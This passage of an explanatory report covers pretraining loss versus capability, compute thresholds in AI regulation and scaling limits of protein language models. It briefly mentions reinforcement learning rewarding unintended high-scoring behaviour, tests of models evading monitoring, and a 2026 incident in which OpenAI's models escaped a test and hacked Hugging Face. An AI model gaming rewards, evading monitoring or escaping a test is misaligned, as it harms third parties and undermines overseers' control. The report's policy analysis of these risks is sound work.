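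OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Random variation is unlikely to have produced the break, because every model was tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage would raise all their losses. The greater risk is that a small sample from one company's code is unrepresentative. Don't Worry About the Vase considers it possible but doubtful that the break is an artefact. The size of the fall supports that view, although the exact slope is less certain.

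### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an "excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also paired the losses of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage lists the pairs:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
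|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the AECI. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning training, a gain of that size would take more than three and a half years. If the AECI matches Epoch AI's scale, the index formula predicts ARC-AGI scores of about 2% for GPT-4o and 68% for o3.

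*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan does. The equal losses support that explanation because they make it unlikely that o1 and o3 had much better base models than GPT-4o. They also fit the common assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o's base model, though two different base models could have the same loss.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, by 0.026, but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's version of the index. This result does not depend on Anthropic's version, since o3 also leads by more than nine points in Epoch AI's own scores.

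The three Claude models, all from Anthropic, show the same pattern. Their scores span ten points with almost no change in loss, and most of the increase came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reasoning training. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Lower loss still goes with a higher score in the table's one comparison between two OpenAI models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher. That fits Kaplan's view of loss as a guide to a pretrained model's strength, but one pair is not much evidence.

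The two measures also show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI found that progress on its capability index, the ECI, accelerated in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss curve bent sharply, but the ECI and another capability measure, the MCI, stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

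Techkoll describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December: models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on how much a model gains from writing thousands of tokens of reasoning. If developers mainly improved models' use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and their single predictions in 2026, the index could have risen steadily while the loss curve bent sharply. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its usual research.

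Pachocki also observes in his post that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity. This supports his view that loss measures something thinking time can't replace, but it also means loss can't measure how much a model gains from thinking time.

### Why a loss limit is not a capability limit

Kaplan's pairs suggest that loss gives a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. A developer whose base model has a low loss can expect at least the ability that ordinary post-training has produced from similar models. Further reinforcement learning can raise that ability substantially without changing the loss. At a loss of 0.904, for instance, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored higher.

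The lower bound usually holds, but it is not guaranteed, because a developer can do post-training badly and scores on some tasks do not improve as loss falls.

Companies would accept a limit on loss as a safety measure, so it must keep models below some level of ability until the companies can monitor them properly. If OpenAI had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.90, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149.

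Kaplan gives three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Another is that a company can change the loss by rearranging training or reformatting the test. For example, if it moved much of the code from pretraining to a later stage, the base model's loss on code would stay high, although the finished model might program just as well. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

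His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to score highly in ways its developers did not intend. Citing Anthropic's post, Lorica adds that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train, and might then make a sudden jump once the limit rose.

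Instead of relying on loss, Kaplan would track several things:

- the model's overall capability
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

He also proposes sharing data with OpenAI and other companies. The last two measures are closer than loss to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they have no simple formula. For example, a test of whether a model can evade monitoring can show only what the testers managed to get it to do. Loss is much easier to calculate and can reveal a stronger base model before post-training, so it would still be useful as an early warning.

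### How fast open models improve at the same loss

Kaplan's pairs show that ability can rise at constant loss, but they include too few models to show how fast it rises. Ivanov estimated the rate from open-weight reasoning models, whose base models anyone can download and test. The sample has 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large to run on the available computer.

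Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. A straight-line formula then predicted the finished model's score:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c shows how much the score rises each year for models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models of each period improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at constant loss was about half as fast:

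6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% range for this share is 35% to 75%. The formula, which uses both loss and release date, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), so that figure does not show how well loss alone predicts ability.

If closed models behaved the same way, a strict limit on loss would cut the speed of AI progress roughly in half. Ivanov notes that this might still be worth doing, and might even be the right amount of slowdown. But he is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially under a limit. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move money and researchers to post-training, which would probably speed up progress at constant loss.

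Release date is also a proxy for everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months. Open-weight developers may have trained on the outputs of stronger closed models or tuned their own models more closely to benchmarks. A company at the frontier has no stronger model's outputs to train on, so its progress at constant loss could be slower.

The study gives some evidence on Ord's concern about code. Losses on the three kinds of text were closely related, and the main result hardly changed when Ivanov used only one of them. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code made its results misleading, but doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the open-weight developers did.

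### Why companies' losses are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. A lower loss could therefore come from a better model, more predictable code or a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces. Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

The tokenizer is the easiest problem to fix. Researchers can convert the total loss to bits and divide it by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. If a model can compress an 11-byte text to 3.3 bits, the loss is 0.30 bits per byte, whether the tokenizer splits the text into three tokens or six.

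The choice of text matters even after this correction. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by Magic, a company that trains coding models, gives losses in bits per byte for four of the company's models, trained with about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares the smallest and largest runs.

| Test text | Loss at about 10²¹ FLOP | Loss at about 10²⁴ FLOP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.194 | 21% |
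| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.383 | 27% |
| Reasoning on mathematics problems | 0.890 | 0.587 | 34% |

The same two models differ by 0.052 bits per byte on code and by 0.303 on mathematics, almost six times as much. Even the slopes of loss curves are therefore only roughly comparable between companies that test on different texts. One company's curve might be steeper only because its test text leaves more room for improvement.

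The choice of test text can also change which model ranks first. In Magic's figures, where lower is better, DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on code, at 0.202 against 0.203, but well behind on mathematics, at 0.678 against 0.619. A model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data, which is why Patel and Han compared their models on benchmarks.

A fair comparison would need an independent group to collect new text of many kinds, keep it secret, and measure every company's base models in bits per byte. Ivanov's study came close to this for open-weight models. For closed models, the companies would have to give the group access to base models they do not normally release.

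### The missing chart of loss against compute

OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

If the training method and data are fixed, loss should fall along one smooth curve as training compute increases, as it did in the experiments behind the scaling laws. Extra compute would explain the lower losses of OpenAI's 2026 models if they lay further along the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, whereas better methods or data would explain them if the models lay well below it. The horizontal distance between the old curve and a new model would measure the gain in compute efficiency.

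Magic published a chart of this kind in September 2026. The curve comes from Magic's own training runs, and the chart also shows leading open-weight base models for comparison. The table shows how many times more compute each of these models used than Magic's method would need to reach the same loss.

| Open-weight model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 times | 45 times | 127 times |
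| Kimi K2 | 31 times | 41 times | 58 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 times | 35 times | 15 times |

Magic says the run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $0.5 million and used roughly half the training compute of GPT-3. The company has an interest in showing that its method is efficient, but its figures still show that training compute can be a misleading way to compare models from different developers, since one model could reach the same loss as another with about one fiftieth of the compute. The factor by which compute differs also varies with the test text, and for Nemotron 3 Ultra it is three times as large on code as on mathematics.

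A similar chart from OpenAI would allow a direct comparison instead of the rough estimate based on GPT-4.5. OpenAI would have to disclose each model's pretraining compute alongside its loss.

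## Compute thresholds in law

Since 2023, several governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need special oversight. Lawmakers who want extra rules for the most capable models have to describe those models before anyone has built or tested them, and developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. These laws test compute as a measure in practice, because a badly placed threshold burdens harmless models or leaves capable ones unexamined.

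### What each threshold triggers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ figure later that year in SB 53.

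| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | Revoked |
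| The same order, for biological sequence models | 10²³ | The same | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with over $500 million in revenue also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ in the bill passed in June 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

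*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models whose training compute had also cost over $100 million. It covered cheaper models too if a developer had spent more than $5 million on compute to distill them from a model above the threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

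The order's biological threshold was a thousandth of its general one. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, would have exceeded the biological threshold if OpenAI had trained it on DNA instead of text. The order treated the same amount of compute as a sign of greater danger in biology, where a fairly small model might help someone design a pathogen. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has a separate threshold for biology.

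### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest case for using compute thresholds in regulation. They argue that a regulator needs a number that is available early, hard to manipulate and possible for outsiders to check. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

Compute is visible in advance because a company has to reserve the chips for a large training run well ahead. One Nvidia A100 chip running at peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so reaching 10²⁵ would take about 53,000 chip-weeks. At a more realistic 30% of peak speed, it would take around 17,500 chips running for ten weeks. If the company rents the chips, their owner can confirm how many it used and for how long without seeing the model or its data.

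Training compute also reflects how much a developer spends. At the prices in Denain and Wu's worked example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million and one of 10²⁶ about $220 million, so a threshold mostly exempts universities and small companies. A developer that evades the threshold by cutting its training compute usually ends up with a weaker model, provided its methods stay the same.

Heim and Koessler see compute as a crude guide to a model's ability and a cruder one to its risk. They would use the threshold as a first filter. A company whose model exceeded it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which precautions were needed. The regulator could remove any that proved unnecessary.

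They are less worried about how companies count operations, because compute grows about fourfold a year and small differences soon stop mattering. That is true of the long-run trend, but the counting method still matters for a company whose model is close to a threshold. Chips can perform about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, and the thresholds count both kinds equally. A company could double its count by switching to 8-bit, without using more chips or time.

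### Models on the wrong side of the line

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds assume people can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. The irregular test scores on breakthrough tasks support the second criticism. Heim and Koessler accept that some of the challenges are relevant but reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose thresholds are meant to serve.

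Their disagreement matters most when a law uses compute to decide how dangerous a model is. A threshold that decides only which models to test can be useful even if it includes many harmless ones, since testing them takes some time and money but does little other damage. But it fails if highly capable models fall below it. The table applies the two general thresholds to four models, using the compute estimates and Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores given earlier.

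| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 | Probably | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | about 2 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 | Yes | Probably |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | under 10²⁶ | 141.8 | Probably | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 | No | No |

Kimi K2 is below both thresholds but scores 14 points higher than GPT-4, which is probably above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most capable of the four models but is also below the 10²⁶ threshold. Its position relative to 10²⁵ is a guess based on its training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars.

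The European Commission can classify a model like Kimi K2 as a systemic risk even though its training compute is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But officials must first notice the model by other means, such as its test scores.

### Which operations to count

The EU drafted its threshold when pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. At that time, counting training operations was almost the same as measuring pretraining, the stage that the scaling laws describe.

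Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator would have to keep recalculating the total if fine-tuning counted. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a pretraining count could miss large gains in capability.

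Reasoning models have weakened the case for leaving post-training out of compute totals. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and that share can grow quickly. The EU AI Act counts post-training and synthetic data generation, whereas Biden's order left out synthetic data. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Even if a threshold counts compute from more stages of development, an operation in one stage can add more to a model's abilities than an operation in another. According to Epoch AI's article, regulators could account for better pretraining methods by updating the threshold periodically. Choosing the right threshold is much harder when a model's abilities depend on how a company divides its compute between stages. A future model could fall far below the threshold and still have abilities well beyond those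 lawmakers had in mind.

The article suggests keeping compute as a measure, because the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear in models from the companies that spend the most on it. It also suggests adding capability tests and expert examinations. Governments could also regulate whole companies or particular uses of AI, which would avoid some of the arguments over what compute counts toward one model's total. SB 53 partly does this by using revenue to decide which companies need a safety framework.

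### The study for the EU

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, examines the EU's rule. Its conclusions are not the Commission's position. Lennart Heim is one of its four authors, so the study is not fully independent of the earlier case for thresholds.

They concluded that cumulative training compute is the best available proxy for a model's abilities before release, but that its link to ability is weakening. After pretraining, compute is only weakly related to average performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on a single task. They say the growing use of reasoning, synthetic data and repeated model updates has complicated the relationship.

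Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using a compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to mark a fixed level of ability. They would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year. They think the present threshold of 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators have limited capacity to examine them.

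Their counting rule would include all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model, with specific exceptions. A regulator could check a company's total by comparing an estimate based on the model's parameters and training tokens with one based on the chips used and the training time. Protected channels for whistleblowers would help uncover undeclared training runs.

They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose false declarations but would also cast suspicion on efficient developers. Magic's method, for example, needed about one fiftieth as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro to reach the same loss on code. A regulator would need access to training records to tell an honest company with efficient methods from one that had hidden most of its compute.

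### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold slowly changes its meaning. Suppose a certain ability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, then two years later it requires:

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The compute needed to train a model with that ability would start at the California threshold and fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The table shows how much this result depends on the rate, which is uncertain.

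| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

A regulator that wanted to keep covering models of the same ability would have to lower the threshold every year. Yet the number of models above a fixed threshold also rises as companies buy more and better chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (both 90% ranges). A regulator that wanted to examine only the largest models would therefore have to raise the threshold.

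A compute threshold meant to cover a fixed level of ability soon differs greatly from one meant to keep pace with the largest training runs. Suppose both start at 10²⁵ FLOP. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, covering the same ability after two years would require lowering the threshold to 2.8 × 10²³. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, keeping pace with them would require raising it to 2.5 × 10²⁶, about 900 times the lower figure.

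There are other reasons to raise a threshold even if models become more efficient. Erben and colleagues note that an ability may become less dangerous once society has learned to defend against it. Heim and Koessler add that cheaper compute brings smaller companies above the threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome for developers and more expensive for regulators to enforce.

One alternative is a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed such a threshold from 2025 to 2028. That steady number would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but companies often keep their largest runs secret. A single enormous run could also lift the threshold above several very capable models, even if it produced a mediocre model.

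### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage from Kaplan that backslashN quotes. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that its future models would be "much bigger" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a note on Simon Willison's blog. They may well have been, but most of the 2026 models were still trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

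A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP appears too high to cover every frontier model. Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with less compute than that is not a "frontier model", whatever it can do, so the law does not require a separate report before its release, though Anthropic may publish one anyway. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

It also counts against the advice Erben and colleagues gave the EU a year earlier, which was to set the threshold at 10²⁶ so that it would select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That threshold would have excluded most of Anthropic's 2026 releases from the automatic presumption of systemic risk. The current threshold of 10²⁵ is safer for the EU, although "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could mean that some Claude models fall below it too.

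Nesov noted in reply to backslashN that Kaplan said "most," so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan's statement also covers only models that Anthropic had released.

An estimate in *my picture of the present in ai* puts Mythos at about 10²⁷. It assumes that Anthropic could use 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In an 8-bit number format, they could perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% of that speed for three months, they would perform:

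(4 × 10²⁰) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This shows what Anthropic's hardware might have allowed, but not how the company used it. Kaplan's remark about inflated estimates is a reason to treat the figure cautiously, but doesn't rule out that figure for the largest model.

A model with a low compute total may also have learned from a larger model, which the total doesn't reflect. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 through distillation. The distillation clause in New York's 2025 bill addressed this only for models whose teacher was above the threshold.

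### A filter needs less accuracy than a ranking

The EU's compute threshold can be useful even if compute does not always rank models correctly by capability, because the threshold only has to select the models that need testing. GPT-4.5 used far more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was less capable, but both would probably face testing, and the results could show which was more capable.

Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for a filter set at 10²⁶ because it concerns models below that threshold, which the filter excludes from testing. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would catch more of them, but regulators would have to examine many ordinary models too. Since models like Kimi K2 can fall below even 10²⁵, regulators also need a way to add a model based on its test scores. They can give most models short tests and reserve expensive examinations for those that do well.

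Even a well-placed compute threshold determines only who must follow the rules. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That reporting threshold concerns the type of incident, so lowering the compute threshold alone would not have changed the officials' conclusion. OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

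International agreements could depend even more heavily on compute. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their improved methods while governments monitored every chip cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, someone might build a dangerous one on a cluster too small to be monitored. Nesov replies that the danger depends on which models have the worrying abilities. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would still have to monitor smaller clusters as methods improved.

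## Protein models and the limits of size

Biden's order set a much lower compute threshold for biological models than for general ones, but it still used compute as a sign of what a model could do. For protein models, that sign can be weak. Larger models are generally better at predicting amino acids and structures, but the largest are often worse than mid-sized ones at predicting which mutations will harm a protein.

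### How a protein model scores a mutation

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model reads each amino acid as one token.

Some protein models learn by predicting the next token, as most text models do. Others, including the widely used ESM-2, learn by filling gaps. The training program hides some of a sequence's amino acids, often 15%, and the model gives a probability for every amino acid that could go in each gap. The loss is calculated as it is for text, but only over the hidden amino acids. The proteins don't need labels, so a model can learn from hundreds of millions of sequences.

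Biologists can use the same probabilities to judge a mutation. As Cai, Kleist and colleagues explain in *AI for Biologists* (2026), a change that makes a sequence much less plausible is more likely to disrupt the protein. The usual score compares the new amino acid with the original one:

score = ln(probability of the new amino acid / probability of the original)

Suppose a protein has leucine at some position, and a model that can't see that position gives these probabilities:

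| Amino acid | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leucine (the original) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Isoleucine | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Aspartic acid | 0.002 | −5.30 |

The model scores replacing leucine with isoleucine as fairly harmless, since the two are chemically similar. It scores replacing leucine with aspartic acid as a serious change, since aspartic acid carries an electric charge. This is zero-shot prediction because the model was not trained on measurements of what mutations do.

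Researchers can check these scores by making hundreds or thousands of variants of one protein and measuring how well each works. ProteinGym, the standard benchmark, collects more than 200 of these experiments. Some measure how stable the protein is or how tightly it binds to another molecule, and others measure how well a cell grows with the altered protein. Researchers call all of these properties "fitness". They compare the model's ranking of the variants with the experimental ranking using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

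### ESM-2 from 8 million to 15 billion parameters

Meta's ESM-2 has six versions trained on the same protein database, so comparing them is a good way to see what size adds. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger versions assigned higher probabilities to natural proteins, as their lower training loss would suggest.

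Structure prediction also improves with size, according to earlier research that Truong and Bepler (2025) summarise in *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model*. This is because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together as proteins evolve, since a change in one can make up for a change in the other. A model that has learned these pairs is better at filling gaps in a sequence, and the pairs also show which parts of the chain are in contact. ESMFold, a program built on ESM-2, uses this information to calculate the position of every atom from a single sequence.

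Structure predictions can improve without more parameters. *One Protein Is All You Need* (2024) kept ESM-2 the same size but gave it a little extra training on just the protein whose structure it was about to predict. On 18 proteins that were difficult for ESMFold, the average match between predicted and real shapes rose from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven predictions improved significantly and two got moderately worse.

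Size had a different effect on mutation scores. Hou and colleagues analysed 154 of ProteinGym's experiments and found that the version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters did best overall. They also report that two other families peak well below their largest size:

| Family | Versions that did better | Versions that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
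| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

The largest xTrimoPGLM model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-3's and six times the threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. Yet it ranks mutations less accurately than a model in the same family with 3% as many parameters.

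Differences between model sizes can be large for a single protein. Hou and colleagues examined PTEN, a tumour suppressor that two laboratories had studied in detail. The 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2 reached a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth and 0.46 with measurements of stability. The 8-million and 15-billion-parameter versions were below 0.3 on both.

### The scaling wall

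Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, concluded in a 2025 essay that protein language models had hit a scaling wall. He observed that, in several model families from different developers, performance at predicting the effects of mutations leveled off at about 1 billion parameters and fell beyond about 5 billion. The best methods on ProteinGym also used related sequences and three-dimensional structures. Even very simple methods that combined the two did better than language models with billions of parameters.

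Related sequences are useful because evolution has already tested many mutations. A program searches a database for relatives of a protein, from other species for example, and lines them up so that matching positions share a column. If nearly every relative has the same amino acid in a column, changing it is probably harmful. The simplest method only counts. If 60% of the relatives have leucine at a position and 0.5% have aspartic acid, the score for that change is:

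ln(0.005 / 0.60) ≈ −4.8

This is the same formula as before, with frequencies in place of a language model's probabilities. EVE, a more advanced method, trains a separate small neural network for each protein on its aligned relatives, so it can also account for positions that change together.

Other models add this information to a language model. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* lists SaProt and TranceptEVE among ProteinGym's top methods. SaProt adds a token for the local shape of the protein to each amino acid, and TranceptEVE combines a language model with EVE. Truong and Bepler's PoET-2 reads a set of related sequences before it scores a protein. It has only 182 million parameters, but its developer advertises "trillion-parameter performance" on the page *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation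 learning*. That phrase is marketing rather than a measurement, since the largest models Wang and colleagues list have about 100 billion parameters. It also implies that a trillion-parameter model would be very good at scoring proteins, which the ProteinGym results give little reason to expect.

These comparisons reflect differences in method as well as size. ESM-2 has to store information about each protein family in its parameters, while PoET-2 can take sequences from the family as input. Retrieving those sequences requires a database search for every protein, and the search finds little for a protein with few known relatives. But the comparisons do show that the right few hundred sequences can help more than billions of extra parameters.

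Some models that read only sequences also come close to methods that use structures. *No Generation without Representation* (2026) reports this for Proust, a model that predicts the next amino acid, on tests of viral mutations.

The wall is partly due to how ProteinGym measures performance. Carlin objects in a blog post that researchers report a single average over very different experiments, from antibody binding to cell growth. Some of the experiments involve proteins that engineers are adapting to a new purpose, and the model gets no information about the molecule the protein is supposed to bind, so a low score may reflect missing information rather than a poor model. But missing information can't easily explain why a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same experiments with the same information.

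### Why a more confident model can do worse

Hou and colleagues traced the decline to how confident the models are. Larger models usually give the original amino acid a higher probability. Because the 20 probabilities at a position add up to one, this leaves less for the alternatives, and all the mutations start to look harmful.

A made-up example shows why that is a problem. Almost any change at one position ruins the protein, while most changes at another are harmless. For each position, the table gives the probability the model assigns to the original amino acid and the score of a typical mutation, assuming the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 19 amino acids.

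| Model | Original at the sensitive position | Original at the tolerant position | Score at the sensitive position | Score at the tolerant position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Moderately confident | 0.80 | 0.15 | −4.33 | −1.21 | 3.12 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.98 | −7.54 | −6.84 | 0.70 |

Only the moderately confident model separates the two positions clearly. The overconfident model still ranks them correctly, but a small error would reverse the order. If it gave the original amino acid at the tolerant position a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.98, it would rank the harmless mutations there as more damaging than those at the other position.

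ESM-2 showed a similar pattern on PTEN. About 20% of the mutations were harmful in laboratory tests. The smallest version of the model gave nearly all the mutations scores close to zero, while the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores.

Across the 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model's typical probability for the original amino acids was about 30%, and worse when it was higher or lower. The same peak appeared in models with very different designs, although it was less pronounced in those that predict the next token. For proteins within the best range, all six versions of ESM-2 did about equally well. The 15-billion-parameter version did worse overall because its probabilities were above that range for more of the proteins.

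The proteins in this analysis differ in many ways besides how confident a model is about them, so it doesn't prove that confidence alone causes the decline. But methods trained on one protein family at a time, such as EVE, did not show the peak. Hou and colleagues also measured how well each model's confidence identifies the positions where mutations are harmful. They sorted positions by the probability the model assigned to the original amino acid and counted how many of the 19 possible mutations at each one were harmful.

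| Model | Harmful mutations where the model is most confident (top 10%) | Harmful mutations where it is least confident (bottom 10%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 8.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | 9.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| ESM3 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| EVE | 12.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

By this measure, the largest ESM-2 model separates important positions from unimportant ones better than the smallest, with a difference of 5.1 compared with 3.2, but it has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters. EVE reaches a difference of 11.2 by training on each protein's relatives.

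Chance also affects the probabilities. ESM-1v, an earlier model from the same series, comes in five copies that have the same design and training data but started from different random numbers. For a protein called Mafg, one copy gave the original amino acids a typical probability of 33% and another gave them 10%. Such differences come from chance rather than from the protein, but they change the mutation scores.

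### Evolutionary history and repeated data

Even a perfectly trained model would reproduce the biases of its database. An amino acid can be common at some position because it works best there, but also because many species inherited it from the same ancestor or because biologists have sequenced one group of organisms far more often than others. Cai and colleagues cite research showing that the probabilities from protein language models partly reflect this uneven sampling.

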